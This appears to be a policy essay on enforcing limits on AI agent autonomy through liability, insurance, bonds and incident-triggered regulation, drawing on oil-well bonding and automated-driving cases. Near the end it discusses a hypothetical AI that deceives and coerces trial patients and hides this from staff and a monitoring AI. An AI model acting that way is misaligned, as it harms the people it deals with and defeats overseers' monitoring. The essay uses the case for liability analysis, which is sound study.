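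The most convincing evidence comes from Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 law that required every oil and gas producer to post a bond. Most producers bought one from an insurer, which promised to pay the state if the producer went out of business and left environmental damage behind. Before the law, a producer with a clean record could pay $100 a year instead. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its licence. Renewal dates depended on when the firm had first applied, so which firms needed bonds first was nearly random.

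The bonds were small. According to the thesis version of the study, Boomhower's *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (2015), a firm could cover up to ten wells with a $25,000 bond and any number with $250,000. Insurers typically charged 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, but upwards of 10% to 15% if a firm looked weak or careless. A safe firm might therefore pay $500 a year for a $25,000 bond, while a risky one might pay $3,750.

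Even so, the law immediately pushed about 6% of producers out of business, on top of the roughly 9% that left in a normal year. Most of them were small, and they had broken environmental rules 42% more often per well than the firms that stayed. Among firms that later closed, the share that left wells unplugged fell by about half. Blowouts, in which a well releases oil or gas uncontrollably, fell by 44% to 67%, depending on the statistical method. These environmental results are less certain than the result on closures because they come from comparing the years before and after the law. But blowouts in neighbouring Louisiana did not drop suddenly at the same time, and the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations of water rules fell among small drillers but not large ones. This is what one would expect if the small firms had been counting on bankruptcy.

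Fines can also have little effect on such firms. In 2001 and 2002, before the bonds were fully in place, Texas failed to collect about two thirds of the penalties it imposed for oil and gas violations, most often because the company had closed and had no assets.

Large companies can create the same problem by keeping dangerous work in a subsidiary. In 1998, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a parent company is directly liable for a subsidiary's pollution only if it manages the subsidiary's pollution-related operations. Taking an active part in the subsidiary's general affairs is not enough, as FindLaw's *Supreme Court Issues Major Decision Limiting Liability of Corporate Parents Under CERCLA* explains. Some regional courts had held parents liable more readily, so the decision gave parents in those regions new protection and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of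 Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries in the two sets of regions and found that the protection raised toxic emissions by 5% to 9%. Production did not seem to grow, but the subsidiaries spent less on controlling pollution. Akey and Appel attribute the increase mainly to less solvent subsidiaries.

These effects are large enough to take seriously, but they don't suggest that limited liability makes most firms reckless. The evidence also applies much better to small deployers than to frontier developers, since none of it concerns companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

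### Compulsory insurance

A firm that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to insure against one. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 might cause a loss of $100,000. If he bought full coverage, 70% of the premium would pay for liability he would otherwise escape. The law therefore has to require insurance.

Suppose the $50 million firm had to insure the whole $1 billion harm. The premium would be $10 million a year without the precaution and $5 million with it, ignoring the insurer's expenses. The firm would spend $2 million on the precaution to save $5 million. If the agent earned only $3 million a year, the firm would not run it, which is also the right result.

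Insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution. If it can't, it must charge the same premium either way, and the firm has no financial reason to take care. Insurance could then make matters worse, because without it the firm had its own $50 million at stake. Even partial cover can weaken care, because paying the premium leaves the insured with less to lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $200,000 who pays a $30,000 premium and would still go bankrupt after an accident, so he has only $170,000 to lose.

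Insurers can reduce accidents when the risk is easy to see, as they did with underground fuel tanks. Federal rules require owners of these tanks to have at least $1 million of cover per leak, from a private insurer or a state fund, according to the Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?*. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) used fourteen years of data on individual sites to study what happened when one state ended its fund. After owners switched to private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%, which prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved more than $400 million. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace old tanks before they leaked. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) also concludes that compulsory insurance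 reduced leaks, and that it can work where fines fail because small firms go bankrupt.

A tank's age changes slowly, but Marlow's manager switched off the approval step in a few seconds. An insurer would therefore want the settings history, or perhaps a live feed of the settings. It might then watch its customers as closely as the state would under continuous surveillance, although customers could at least choose their insurer.

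Deliberate violations are harder to insure. Trout notes that injurers can't buy cover for intentional attacks or misuse, and Shavell notes that they can't insure against criminal fines and some civil penalties. Marlow's insurer might refuse to pay for the fire because the manager deliberately disabled the approval step. The neighbour would then be no better off than if Marlow had no insurance. Lawmakers could solve this by making the insurer pay the victim and then recover the money from Marlow. Under Texas bonds, the insurer similarly pays the state and then pursues the oil producer.

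### When insurers reduce risk

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues that insurers reduce harm only if they charge careful customers less, check what customers do, refuse the worst risks and leave customers with part of the loss. Some insurers have also paid for safety research. But insurers have underpriced risks to win business, and some have encouraged customers to comply only superficially or to hide information that might help a plaintiff.

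Trout thinks insurers could help most with rare, very large accidents that harm outsiders. Insurance adds less for faulty products, which customers can often avoid, and for frequent small losses, from which firms learn quickly. He favours a narrow requirement for leading developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly. A single insurer would not have to relax its safety demands to keep customers. A developer could not use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still bear the risk itself.

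A scheme like this would do little about small deployers such as Marlow, which would need ordinary insurance policies from insurers that can price the risk across thousands of similar firms.

As of late 2025, ordinary business policies probably covered most of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from chatbots' false answers, although few policies mentioned AI. A policy for professional errors might cover a bug introduced by a coding agent, and a general liability policy might cover an injury caused by an AI-controlled product. But insurers had begun to exclude AI from their policies, and the insurance data company Verisk was preparing standard exclusions for generative AI. Other insurers were trying out policies written for AI. Almost all existing policies excluded war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payout on each claim. Trout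 concludes that the economy is largely uninsured against AI catastrophes.

If insurance exclusions spread, a law requiring insurance might in practice forbid some agents, because no insurer would cover them. A refusal could be a useful warning that an agent is dangerous, but insurers might also refuse to cover a safe agent because they lack data about it.

### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required nuclear plant operators to insure against a catastrophe since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The operator of a large reactor must buy the most private insurance available, now $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, the operators of all large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million for each one they own. With some 95 reactors, these contributions could total about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how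 to compensate the remaining victims.

When operators in an industry each promise money to a shared fund, victims can collect far more than one operator might have, and every operator has a reason to worry about how safely the others work. Five AI developers that each promised $20 billion could offer victims $100 billion after a disaster at any one of them. They would probably also want to inspect one another, which might help restrain a race among them.

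But the cap shifts the cost of the worst accidents from the industry to victims and taxpayers, which weakens the industry's incentive to prevent them. The scheme also depends on the government knowing where every reactor is. Nuclear operators need a licence, and federal inspectors work at their plants full time. Price-Anderson is therefore a precedent for adding insurance to strict supervision, but a poor precedent for replacing supervision with liability.

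### Minimum assets, bonds and deposits

A government could allow only firms with a certain level of assets to run unsupervised agents. Unlike insurance, an asset requirement leaves the firm's own money at stake, so it doesn't weaken the firm's incentive to be careful. But it excludes small firms indiscriminately. Shavell gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of harm, but whose expected harm is only about $100,000 because accidents are unlikely. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would gladly pay $100,000 for the risk they create.

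Under strict liability, the $2 million precaution made financial sense only for firms with more than $400 million in assets, and a minimum asset requirement that high would exclude nearly every deployer. Officials would also have to keep checking, because a firm could pass the asset test and then pay the money out to its owners. Compulsory insurance is less restrictive, since a firm with a profitable plan can borrow to pay the premium.

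A bond sets aside money for a specific purpose. Marlow could post one for about $312,000 before it switched on its agent. With good records, a penalty of that size would cancel its gain from twenty unapproved orders. At the rates Texas insurers charged, the bond would cost about $3,000 to $8,000 a year if Marlow seemed safe and perhaps $47,000 if it didn't. The bond could pay the penalty for a breach even if no one was hurt, as long as the law provided for that.

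Deposits could also penalize users whom no court can find. The company hosting an agent could collect money in advance, hold it in escrow, and surrender it if the authorities proved a violation. They would only need to trace the violation to the account, without identifying the user. But a user who ran an open model on a private machine would avoid this penalty because no host would collect a deposit.

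Governments tend to set bonds too low. *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that bonds in 11 of 13 states are too small to cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned oil or gas well. Federal rules are now stricter. They require a bond of at least $500,000 for all of an operator's wells in one state, and operators with a history of violations may have to post more, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026). Rules limiting AI autonomy could likewise raise a firm's bond after each breach.

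### Making richer companies pay

Lawmakers could instead hold a richer company liable for harm a poorer one causes. Shavell finds that this encourages care when the richer company can observe and control the poorer one. A host that might owe $3 million for Marlow's fire could refuse to run purchasing agents unless their approval steps stayed on. A developer that has released an open model can't impose that condition, so making it liable would provide more money for victims but prevent less harm.

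Companies may respond to liability by passing risks to someone else. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that oil and gas companies often transfer wells that earn little, and these wells are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. The study tracked transfers in four states between 1992 and 2023, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Recently transferred wells were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged at the end of their lives. Some buyers may run old wells more cheaply, but sellers may also be avoiding plugging costs, which are typically $22,000 to $180,000 per well.

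An AI company could likewise have a thinly funded contractor run its riskiest agents. The law could discourage this by keeping the company liable for a few years after it hands the agents over, or by allowing handovers only to firms with enough insurance. Lawmakers should also avoid a rule, like the one in the pollution decision, that makes a parent company liable only if it manages its subsidiary's safety, because the rule could give the parent a reason not to get involved in safety.

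### Personal liability

Shavell notes that the threat of prison might restrain people whose assets are too small for damages to deter, though prison costs society far more than a fine. The owner of a shell company can dissolve it after a disaster, but that wouldn't end a prosecution of the owner. Aguirre's proposal to hold executives personally liable, and Khanna's to prosecute people who knowingly deploy unauthorised systems, would therefore reach some violators whom larger fines would not.

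Prison does not compensate victims, and it also deters less if violations are rarely detected. It suits deliberate violations better than accidents. At Marlow, prosecutors could easily prove that the manager used the switch but might struggle to prove that the owners wanted him to. The owners could then keep the profits while an employee risked prison. To prevent this, the law could require the owners to name one senior person who must approve any change to the agent's supervision, and forbid the company to pay that person's fines. Neither rule would help with someone in a country that refuses extradition.

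### The checks that come first

Several of these remedies would make after-the-fact enforcement less light than its supporters suggest.

| Remedy | What officials must do before any harm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Register deployers and confirm their cover | Deliberate breaches and fines |
| Minimum assets | Register deployers and examine their accounts repeatedly | Excludes small, careful firms |
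| Bonds or deposits | Register deployers, or make hosts collect the money | Amounts are often too low |
| Liability for richer companies | Nothing | Open models and poor contractors |
| Personal or criminal liability | Nothing | Accidents and people abroad |

Checking that a firm has insurance is much easier than inspecting its conduct, as Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther point out. If 100,000 firms ran AI agents and an official needed ten minutes to check each policy, about ten people could check them all every year. Inspecting each firm for four hours would take about 235 people. Officials could also accept several kinds of proof that a firm can pay, as they do for fuel tanks. EPA (2014) lists insurance, guarantees, letters of credit, trust funds and bonds.

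A register of deployers would also help random auditors, but the firms most likely to break the limit are also the least likely to register. Hosts could refuse to run agents for unregistered firms. But with open models, the authorities might not discover that a firm was uninsured until after an accident.

### Testing a bond requirement

A government could learn how much ability to pay matters by copying the Texas rollout. It might require a $300,000 bond from each deployer on the anniversary of its registration, then compare firms that already had bonds with those still waiting. Anonymous counts of unapproved orders would show whether violations fell. If they fell mainly among firms with few assets, those firms had probably been relying on bankruptcy to avoid paying for harm. If violations didn't fall at all, firms may not expect to be caught, and better detection would help more than a larger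 bond. Researchers would also have to track agents that moved to contractors, since a firm's violations might seem to fall only because its contractors were now committing them.

Insurers need a separate test, because compulsory insurance prevents little harm if they can't tell careful firms from careless ones. Researchers could give several insurers a year of settings histories from 500 firms, ask each insurer to quote premiums, and then check whether the firms with the highest quotes broke the limit more often the following year. If a second group of insurers predicted violations just as well from the usual application forms alone, insurers wouldn't need the settings histories.

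## What crash-triggered regulation of automated driving has achieved

Automated driving is the longest-running case of governments policing machine autonomy mainly after incidents. In the United States, no federal official approves an automated driving system before it goes on sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not how well software must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for defects once the vehicles are on the road. States decide who may operate them, and some, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

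If NHTSA suspects a defect, it opens a preliminary evaluation and may follow it with a more thorough engineering analysis. Companies usually recall the vehicles voluntarily, and for software this normally means sending an update. If a company declines, a panel considers whether the agency should force a recall, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla’s ‘full self-driving’ mode*.

### The crash-reporting order

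Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required certain companies to report crashes. It distinguishes fully automated systems, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, which do all the driving within set conditions, from "Level 2" systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. The order covers a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives the current terms, which took effect in June 2025.

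| What happened | Fully automated system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| Vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Lesser property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, or the automated vehicle struck something or crashed alone | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
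| Near miss without an impact | No report | No report |

The order names 106 companies. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year on fully automated systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems, not counting updates. It estimates all the paperwork takes 19,208 hours a year, which is about ten full-time jobs across the industry.

A company must report a crash as soon as it hears of it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't confirmed the facts. But it may never hear of a crash in a privately owned car. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit more data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more. Companies also don't have to report how far their vehicles drive, so the crash totals can't show whose system is safest.

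Some commenters on the order wanted it to cover near misses, but NHTSA refused because of the extra work for companies. It also rejected proposals for independent verification and tamper-resistant records, saying that it already checks companies' reports against police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Such checks are possible because a crash usually leaves witnesses and wreckage.

### Uber in Tempe

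On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber stopped testing immediately, and Arizona's governor suspended its tests in the state eight days later. Within two weeks of the crash, Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family for an undisclosed sum.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which also investigates air accidents, reached its findings 20 months after the crash. The car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over, was watching a television show on her phone. The board blamed her inattention, Uber's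 weak safety culture and Arizona's lack of oversight.

Uber had changed its practice long before the findings came out. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two operators in each car, monitored them and left the Volvo's automatic braking on. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The operator in the crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, more than five years later, and received three years' probation. By then Uber had sold its self-driving division.

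The governor's order and the public outcry therefore seem to have affected Uber more than any court did. But both came after a death that Uber had reason to fear. Five days before the crash, a manager had warned executives that test cars were being damaged nearly every other day. Under the current reporting order, Uber would have to report many such crashes if the automated system was on at the time.

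### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise staff met regulators the day after the crash but did not mention the dragging, and Cruise left it out of its first reports to NHTSA. A law firm that Cruise hired found that the staff had tried to play the full video in these meetings instead of describing the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had probably interrupted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash.

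Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change what the software did after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later reportedly paid the pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of filing a false report. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise.

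The suspension took Cruise's cars off California's streets within weeks and made concealment very damaging to the company, which the fines could not do. It is less clear how much the suspension contributed to the end of Cruise's robotaxi business, which General Motors stopped funding in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's case comes closest to involving a limit on autonomy, because drivers must supervise Autopilot whenever they use it. NHTSA first investigated the system after a driver died in Florida in May 2016, and closed that inquiry eight months later without finding a defect. It opened another in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot repeatedly hit vehicles at emergency scenes.

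The second investigation took 32 months. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes an analysis of 956 crashes. Investigators set aside about half, for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211, the car had a frontal collision that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In 111, the car left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering. In 145, the car left a slippery road. Foreseeable driver misuse appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged drivers to trust it but did too little to keep them attentive.

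Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall 2,031,220 cars. By January 2026, the update had reached 2,007,492 of them, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). It is much less clear that the update worked. NHTSA opened a new inquiry because of 20 crashes after the update and its own early tests (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). Owners had to opt in to part of the fix, and drivers could easily reverse it, much as Marlow's manager could switch off the approval step. Fortune (2024) reported that investigators could find no difference between the warnings drivers received before and after the recall. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

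The largest damages came from an April 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Carrier Management (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV whose occupants were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was injured. Tesla had said it could not find the crash data, but the plaintiffs' expert recovered it from the car's computer.

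In August 2025, more than six years after the crash, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, Angulo was to receive $23.1 million in compensation and Benavides' estate $19.5 million, and the two would share another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed.

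The punitive damages are about 4.7 times the compensation, a ratio that under Polinsky and Shavell's rule would be right for a company with about an 18% chance of being held liable. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would cut them to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which has also filed a brief supporting Tesla, lists the appeal as pending.

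The verdict has changed how Tesla handles lawsuits. By February 2026, the company had settled at least four more Autopilot cases instead of risking trials (Electrek, 2026). The verdict may also influence other carmakers, which feared that juries would blame them even when drivers behave recklessly (Fortune, 2025). It is harder to tell whether the verdict made Autopilot safer, because the recall came before it and Tesla has changed the software many times. In December 2025, a California judge found Tesla's marketing of Autopilot misleading and recommended a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars. That threat had a clearer effect, as Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided the suspension.

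### Investigations in 2026

Waymo has had a similar problem with a repair. Its robotaxis sometimes stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the flashing ended. These violations rarely involve an impact, so the reporting order doesn't cover them. School districts found them through bus cameras that record passing cars. By January 2026 the Austin district had counted 23, according to Education Week (2026).

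Waymo updated its software on 17 November 2025 and said its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did, but the district reported five more violations that month (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)). Waymo issued a formal recall in December. Eleven months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the update was complete (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)).

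Regulation can work much faster after a crash. A Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, and Waymo's report led NHTSA to open an investigation five days later (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Avride, a smaller robotaxi company, recalled all 223 affected vehicles 106 days after NHTSA began investigating 16 crashes. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* notes that all of those cars had a safety monitor in the driver's seat.

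Companies sometimes act before the regulator does. After problems around construction zones, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had a fix. It decided on a recall on 8 June 2026, began the update on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026).

Other cases are slower or end with little action. NHTSA has been investigating Tesla's more advanced "Full Self-Driving" system since 2024 over crashes in poor visibility, such as fog. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis covering more than 3 million cars, after nine incidents that killed one person and injured two. In April it closed an inquiry into a feature that lets users move parked Teslas by phone, after finding about 100 minor crashes and no injuries (Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026)).

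NHTSA's newest investigation concerns openpilot, a driver-assistance program that, like an open AI model, is freely available. Owners can add it to their own cars with a device sold by comma.ai. The investigation began in September and covers five crashes into stopped vehicles that killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

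The federal government is dropping the requirement that fully automated vehicles have a brake pedal (Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026)). But it is also drafting requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road, which would apply before a crash (Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026)). A planned rule listed by OMB, the White House budget office, would identify driving skills to assess through repeatable tests. NHTSA also intends to turn its crash-reporting order into a permanent regulation. After five years of collecting crash reports, the agency seems to have concluded that it needs driving standards as well.

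### Approval before use in Europe and Britain

European carmakers need approval before they sell a new type of vehicle. A national authority has the vehicle tested and, if it is fully automated, also audits how the company manages safety. Approval in one member state is normally valid in all of them. At first, the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles allowed only 1,500 cars of each type per year.

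Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines approval with investigation. The government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. The safety standard must be at least that of a careful and competent human driver. A named company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and the regulator can fine that company, order changes or suspend the authorisation. Separate inspectors can enter premises and seize evidence to find out why an incident happened, but they do not decide who was to blame. Under the Act, it can be a crime to withhold safety information, as Cruise did in the United States.

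| | United States | European Union | Britain under the 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | The maker certifies the vehicle, and some states require a permit | A national authority approves the type | The government authorises the vehicle |
| Who answers for the driving | Depends on state law | Depends mainly on national law | A company named in advance |
| After an incident | Crash reports, federal investigation, recall, and loss of any state permit | Reports by the maker, recall, and loss of approval | Fines, orders, loss of authorisation, and a no-blame inquiry |

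Requiring approval in advance can keep a flawed system off the road, but it can also delay a good one. In March 2026, according to CBT News, the Dutch authority was still reviewing Tesla's Full Self-Driving system while American regulators were investigating it in cars already on the road. The Dutch caution looks sensible for a system that may fail in fog, but delaying a system that drives better than people do could lead to more deaths. Waymo's own researchers report far fewer injuries per mile for its cars than for human drivers in the same cities.

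No published study appears to compare the safety of automated vehicles under the three systems. Europe has had few driverless cars, and the British government planned to bring its full scheme into force only in the second half of 2027. The American crash data do not include miles driven. In 2015, researchers in Michigan and Sweden compared ordinary cars built to American and European standards. The European cars protected people better in frontal and side crashes, and the American cars did so in rollovers, but these differences reflect what the standards require rather than who checks compliance. To learn whether prior approval makes automated driving safer, researchers would need crash rates per mile for the same software on similar roads under different rules.

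### What carries over to AI agents

Crashes suit after-the-fact enforcement unusually well because they are easy to see, happen in one place and occur often enough to reveal patterns. If authorities learned of only one in twenty of an AI agent's violations, the agent would have to commit about 320 before they had as many reports as NHTSA had of Avride's crashes. Most breaches of an autonomy limit are more like the school-bus violations, which nobody would have counted if cameras had not already been recording.

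It is also easier to establish what happened and who was responsible after a car crash than after an incident involving an AI agent. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver in a fatal crash in Texas had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. An agent's logs could settle similar disputes if the host keeps them. But an agent running on an open model may leave nothing that identifies its operator, whereas even a car running openpilot has a number plate and a registered owner.

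The reporting order would be easy to adapt to AI agents. A law could define an incident as objectively as NHTSA defines a crash, for example as an unapproved payment that someone later reversed. It could also require companies to report allegations before verifying them. A company that hosts an agent can update every copy it runs, as Waymo does with its fleet, but nobody can recall an open model that users have already downloaded.

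The authorities would also need a quick way to stop a dangerous agent. California could halt Cruise in 22 days because Cruise needed a permit, but Marlow needs no permit to run a purchasing agent. If the law relied only on penalties, the agent would keep running during the investigation. Instead of licensing every deployer, lawmakers could let officials order a firm or its host to suspend an agent, as the AI Kill Switch Act would for the largest developers. Problems with Tesla's and Waymo's repairs suggest that officials should test the fix before lifting the order.

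Automated driving also shows that human supervision, on which any autonomy limit depends, can fail. Uber's operator was watching television, many Autopilot drivers weren't paying attention, and Avride's monitors did not prevent 16 crashes. A rule requiring human approval of AI agents' actions could fail in the same way. Inspectors could test for this by adding absurd orders to the approval queue, such as forty truckloads of goods for a firm with a small warehouse, and counting how many the supervisor rejects.

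NHTSA could afford to learn from Avride's 16 crashes because they caused only one reported injury, and a minor one.

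## Whether catastrophic harms allow waiting

Waiting for an incident is reasonable only if someone can pay for the harm afterwards and a court can make them do so. By that standard, harms from AI fall into three classes. The responsible firm and its insurers can cover most harms. Others would be uninsurable but would probably follow near misses from the same danger. The rest would be uninsurable and would either come without warning or leave no working court to judge them.

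How much harm ordinary damages can cover depends on how much insurance a firm can buy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says liability policies tend to top out at around $10 billion. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the cost of a safety rule, so $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths. Weil would start with a low limit and let developers raise it by buying more insurance. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, ordinary damages would cover harm up to that amount, and only the risk of greater harm would need special treatment.

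For harms that violators can pay for, the case for waiting until after an incident is strong as long as victims notice the harm and violators carry enough insurance. The law accepts payment for deaths caused by cars and factories even though money can't undo them, and a firm that expects to pay for each death still has a reason to prevent it.

Beyond that limit, a gamble can benefit the developer at everyone else's expense. Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a system that also has a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The developer's expected gain is about $50 billion. At $10 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion. If the developer's profit is the only benefit, the world's expected net loss is $30 billion, and no court could collect damages after the world was destroyed.

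### Charging the catastrophe to the near miss

Weil proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a harm that its developer can pay for, but the system could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss is $10 million, so a developer that had to bear it would spend up to $10 million to remove the risk. If the system also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a related near miss, punitive damages for the near miss would have to be $10 billion, a thousand times the expected loss, to cost the developer the same $10 million on average.

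In general, if a catastrophe of size *H* has probability *p* and a near miss has probability *q*, the award for a near miss should be *pH*/*q*. This is Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier again, except that here the developer escapes payment because the damages for a catastrophe would be too large to collect.

Weil's worked example leaves out the division by *q*. An AI system recruiting patients for a trial of a risky drug deceives and coerces them, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each patient receives $20 million in punitive damages. This award makes the developer bear the full expected loss only if a near miss was certain. If the chance of a near miss was 10%, the developer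 expected to pay only $200 million in punitive damages, and the total punitive award should have been $20 billion.

The table shows the award needed for a $10 trillion catastrophe. Awards of this size may exceed the developer's assets, which is the problem near-miss damages were supposed to solve.

| Chance of catastrophe | Near miss: 1 in 10 | Near miss: 1 in 1,000 | Near miss: 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
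| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $1 trillion | $100 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $1 trillion | $100 trillion | $10,000 trillion |

Whether a developer can pay near-miss damages depends on how much more likely the near miss is than the catastrophe. A $10 trillion harm is 200 times the assets of a developer worth $50 billion, so that developer can pay the award only if near misses are at least 200 times as likely as the catastrophe. If only one near miss in ten ends in a judgment, they must be 2,000 times as likely. For human extinction, valued as above, they must be 1.6 million times as likely even if every near miss reaches a court. Near-miss damages therefore look most promising for disasters just above the insurable limit. For a $200 billion harm, four near misses per catastrophe would be enough.

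### Objections to near-miss damages

One objection is that nobody knows how to estimate a one-in-a-million chance for a system that has failed once. Weil replies, as he does for liability in general, that a regulator would have to make a similar estimate with less evidence. Experts for each side could test the failed system to see whether the outcome could have been much worse. He adds that juries needn't be precise, because developers respond to the award they expect. Random errors therefore do little damage as long as juries don't consistently award too much or too little.

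That last reply fails if the larger awards would bankrupt the developer. Suppose half of juries would award $2 billion and the other half $18 billion, so the average is the correct $10 billion. A developer worth $12 billion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only $7 billion. A regulator may also need less information than a jury. It only has to conclude that the risk is too high to refuse permission, whereas a jury's award would be ten times larger if the chance was one in 100,000 rather than one in a million.

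The economist Robin Hanson has suggested giving juries less discretion. They would compare the incident with a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone, and a fixed formula would increase the damages for each item it matched. Weil considers the formula arbitrary because it gives every item the same weight and many are matters of degree. He would welcome a better formula with inputs that juries could easily estimate, and he notes that legislators could make it binding.

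The doctrine would also be new. Courts now award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil's drug-trial award is 200 times the compensation, far above the ratios the U.S. Supreme Court normally allows. He does not expect judges to rewrite the law of punitive damages, and he points out that they haven't followed Polinsky and Shavell either. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement. That would also give developers fair warning, which might answer some of the constitutional objections.

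Courts would have to identify which accidents are near misses. Weil's test is whether the precautions that would prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the risk of the catastrophe. At Marlow, telling the agent how much the warehouse could hold would probably have prevented the fire, but it would not stop an agent from deceiving its supervisors. A court should therefore add little or nothing to the neighbour's $3 million. The drug-trial system deceived all its intended supervisors, and preventing that would plausibly prevent much worse deceptions too. Its developer could reply that the system aimed only to finish the trial and would never have attempted anything larger. Weil doubts that a developer could show it had good reason to be sure of that beforehand.

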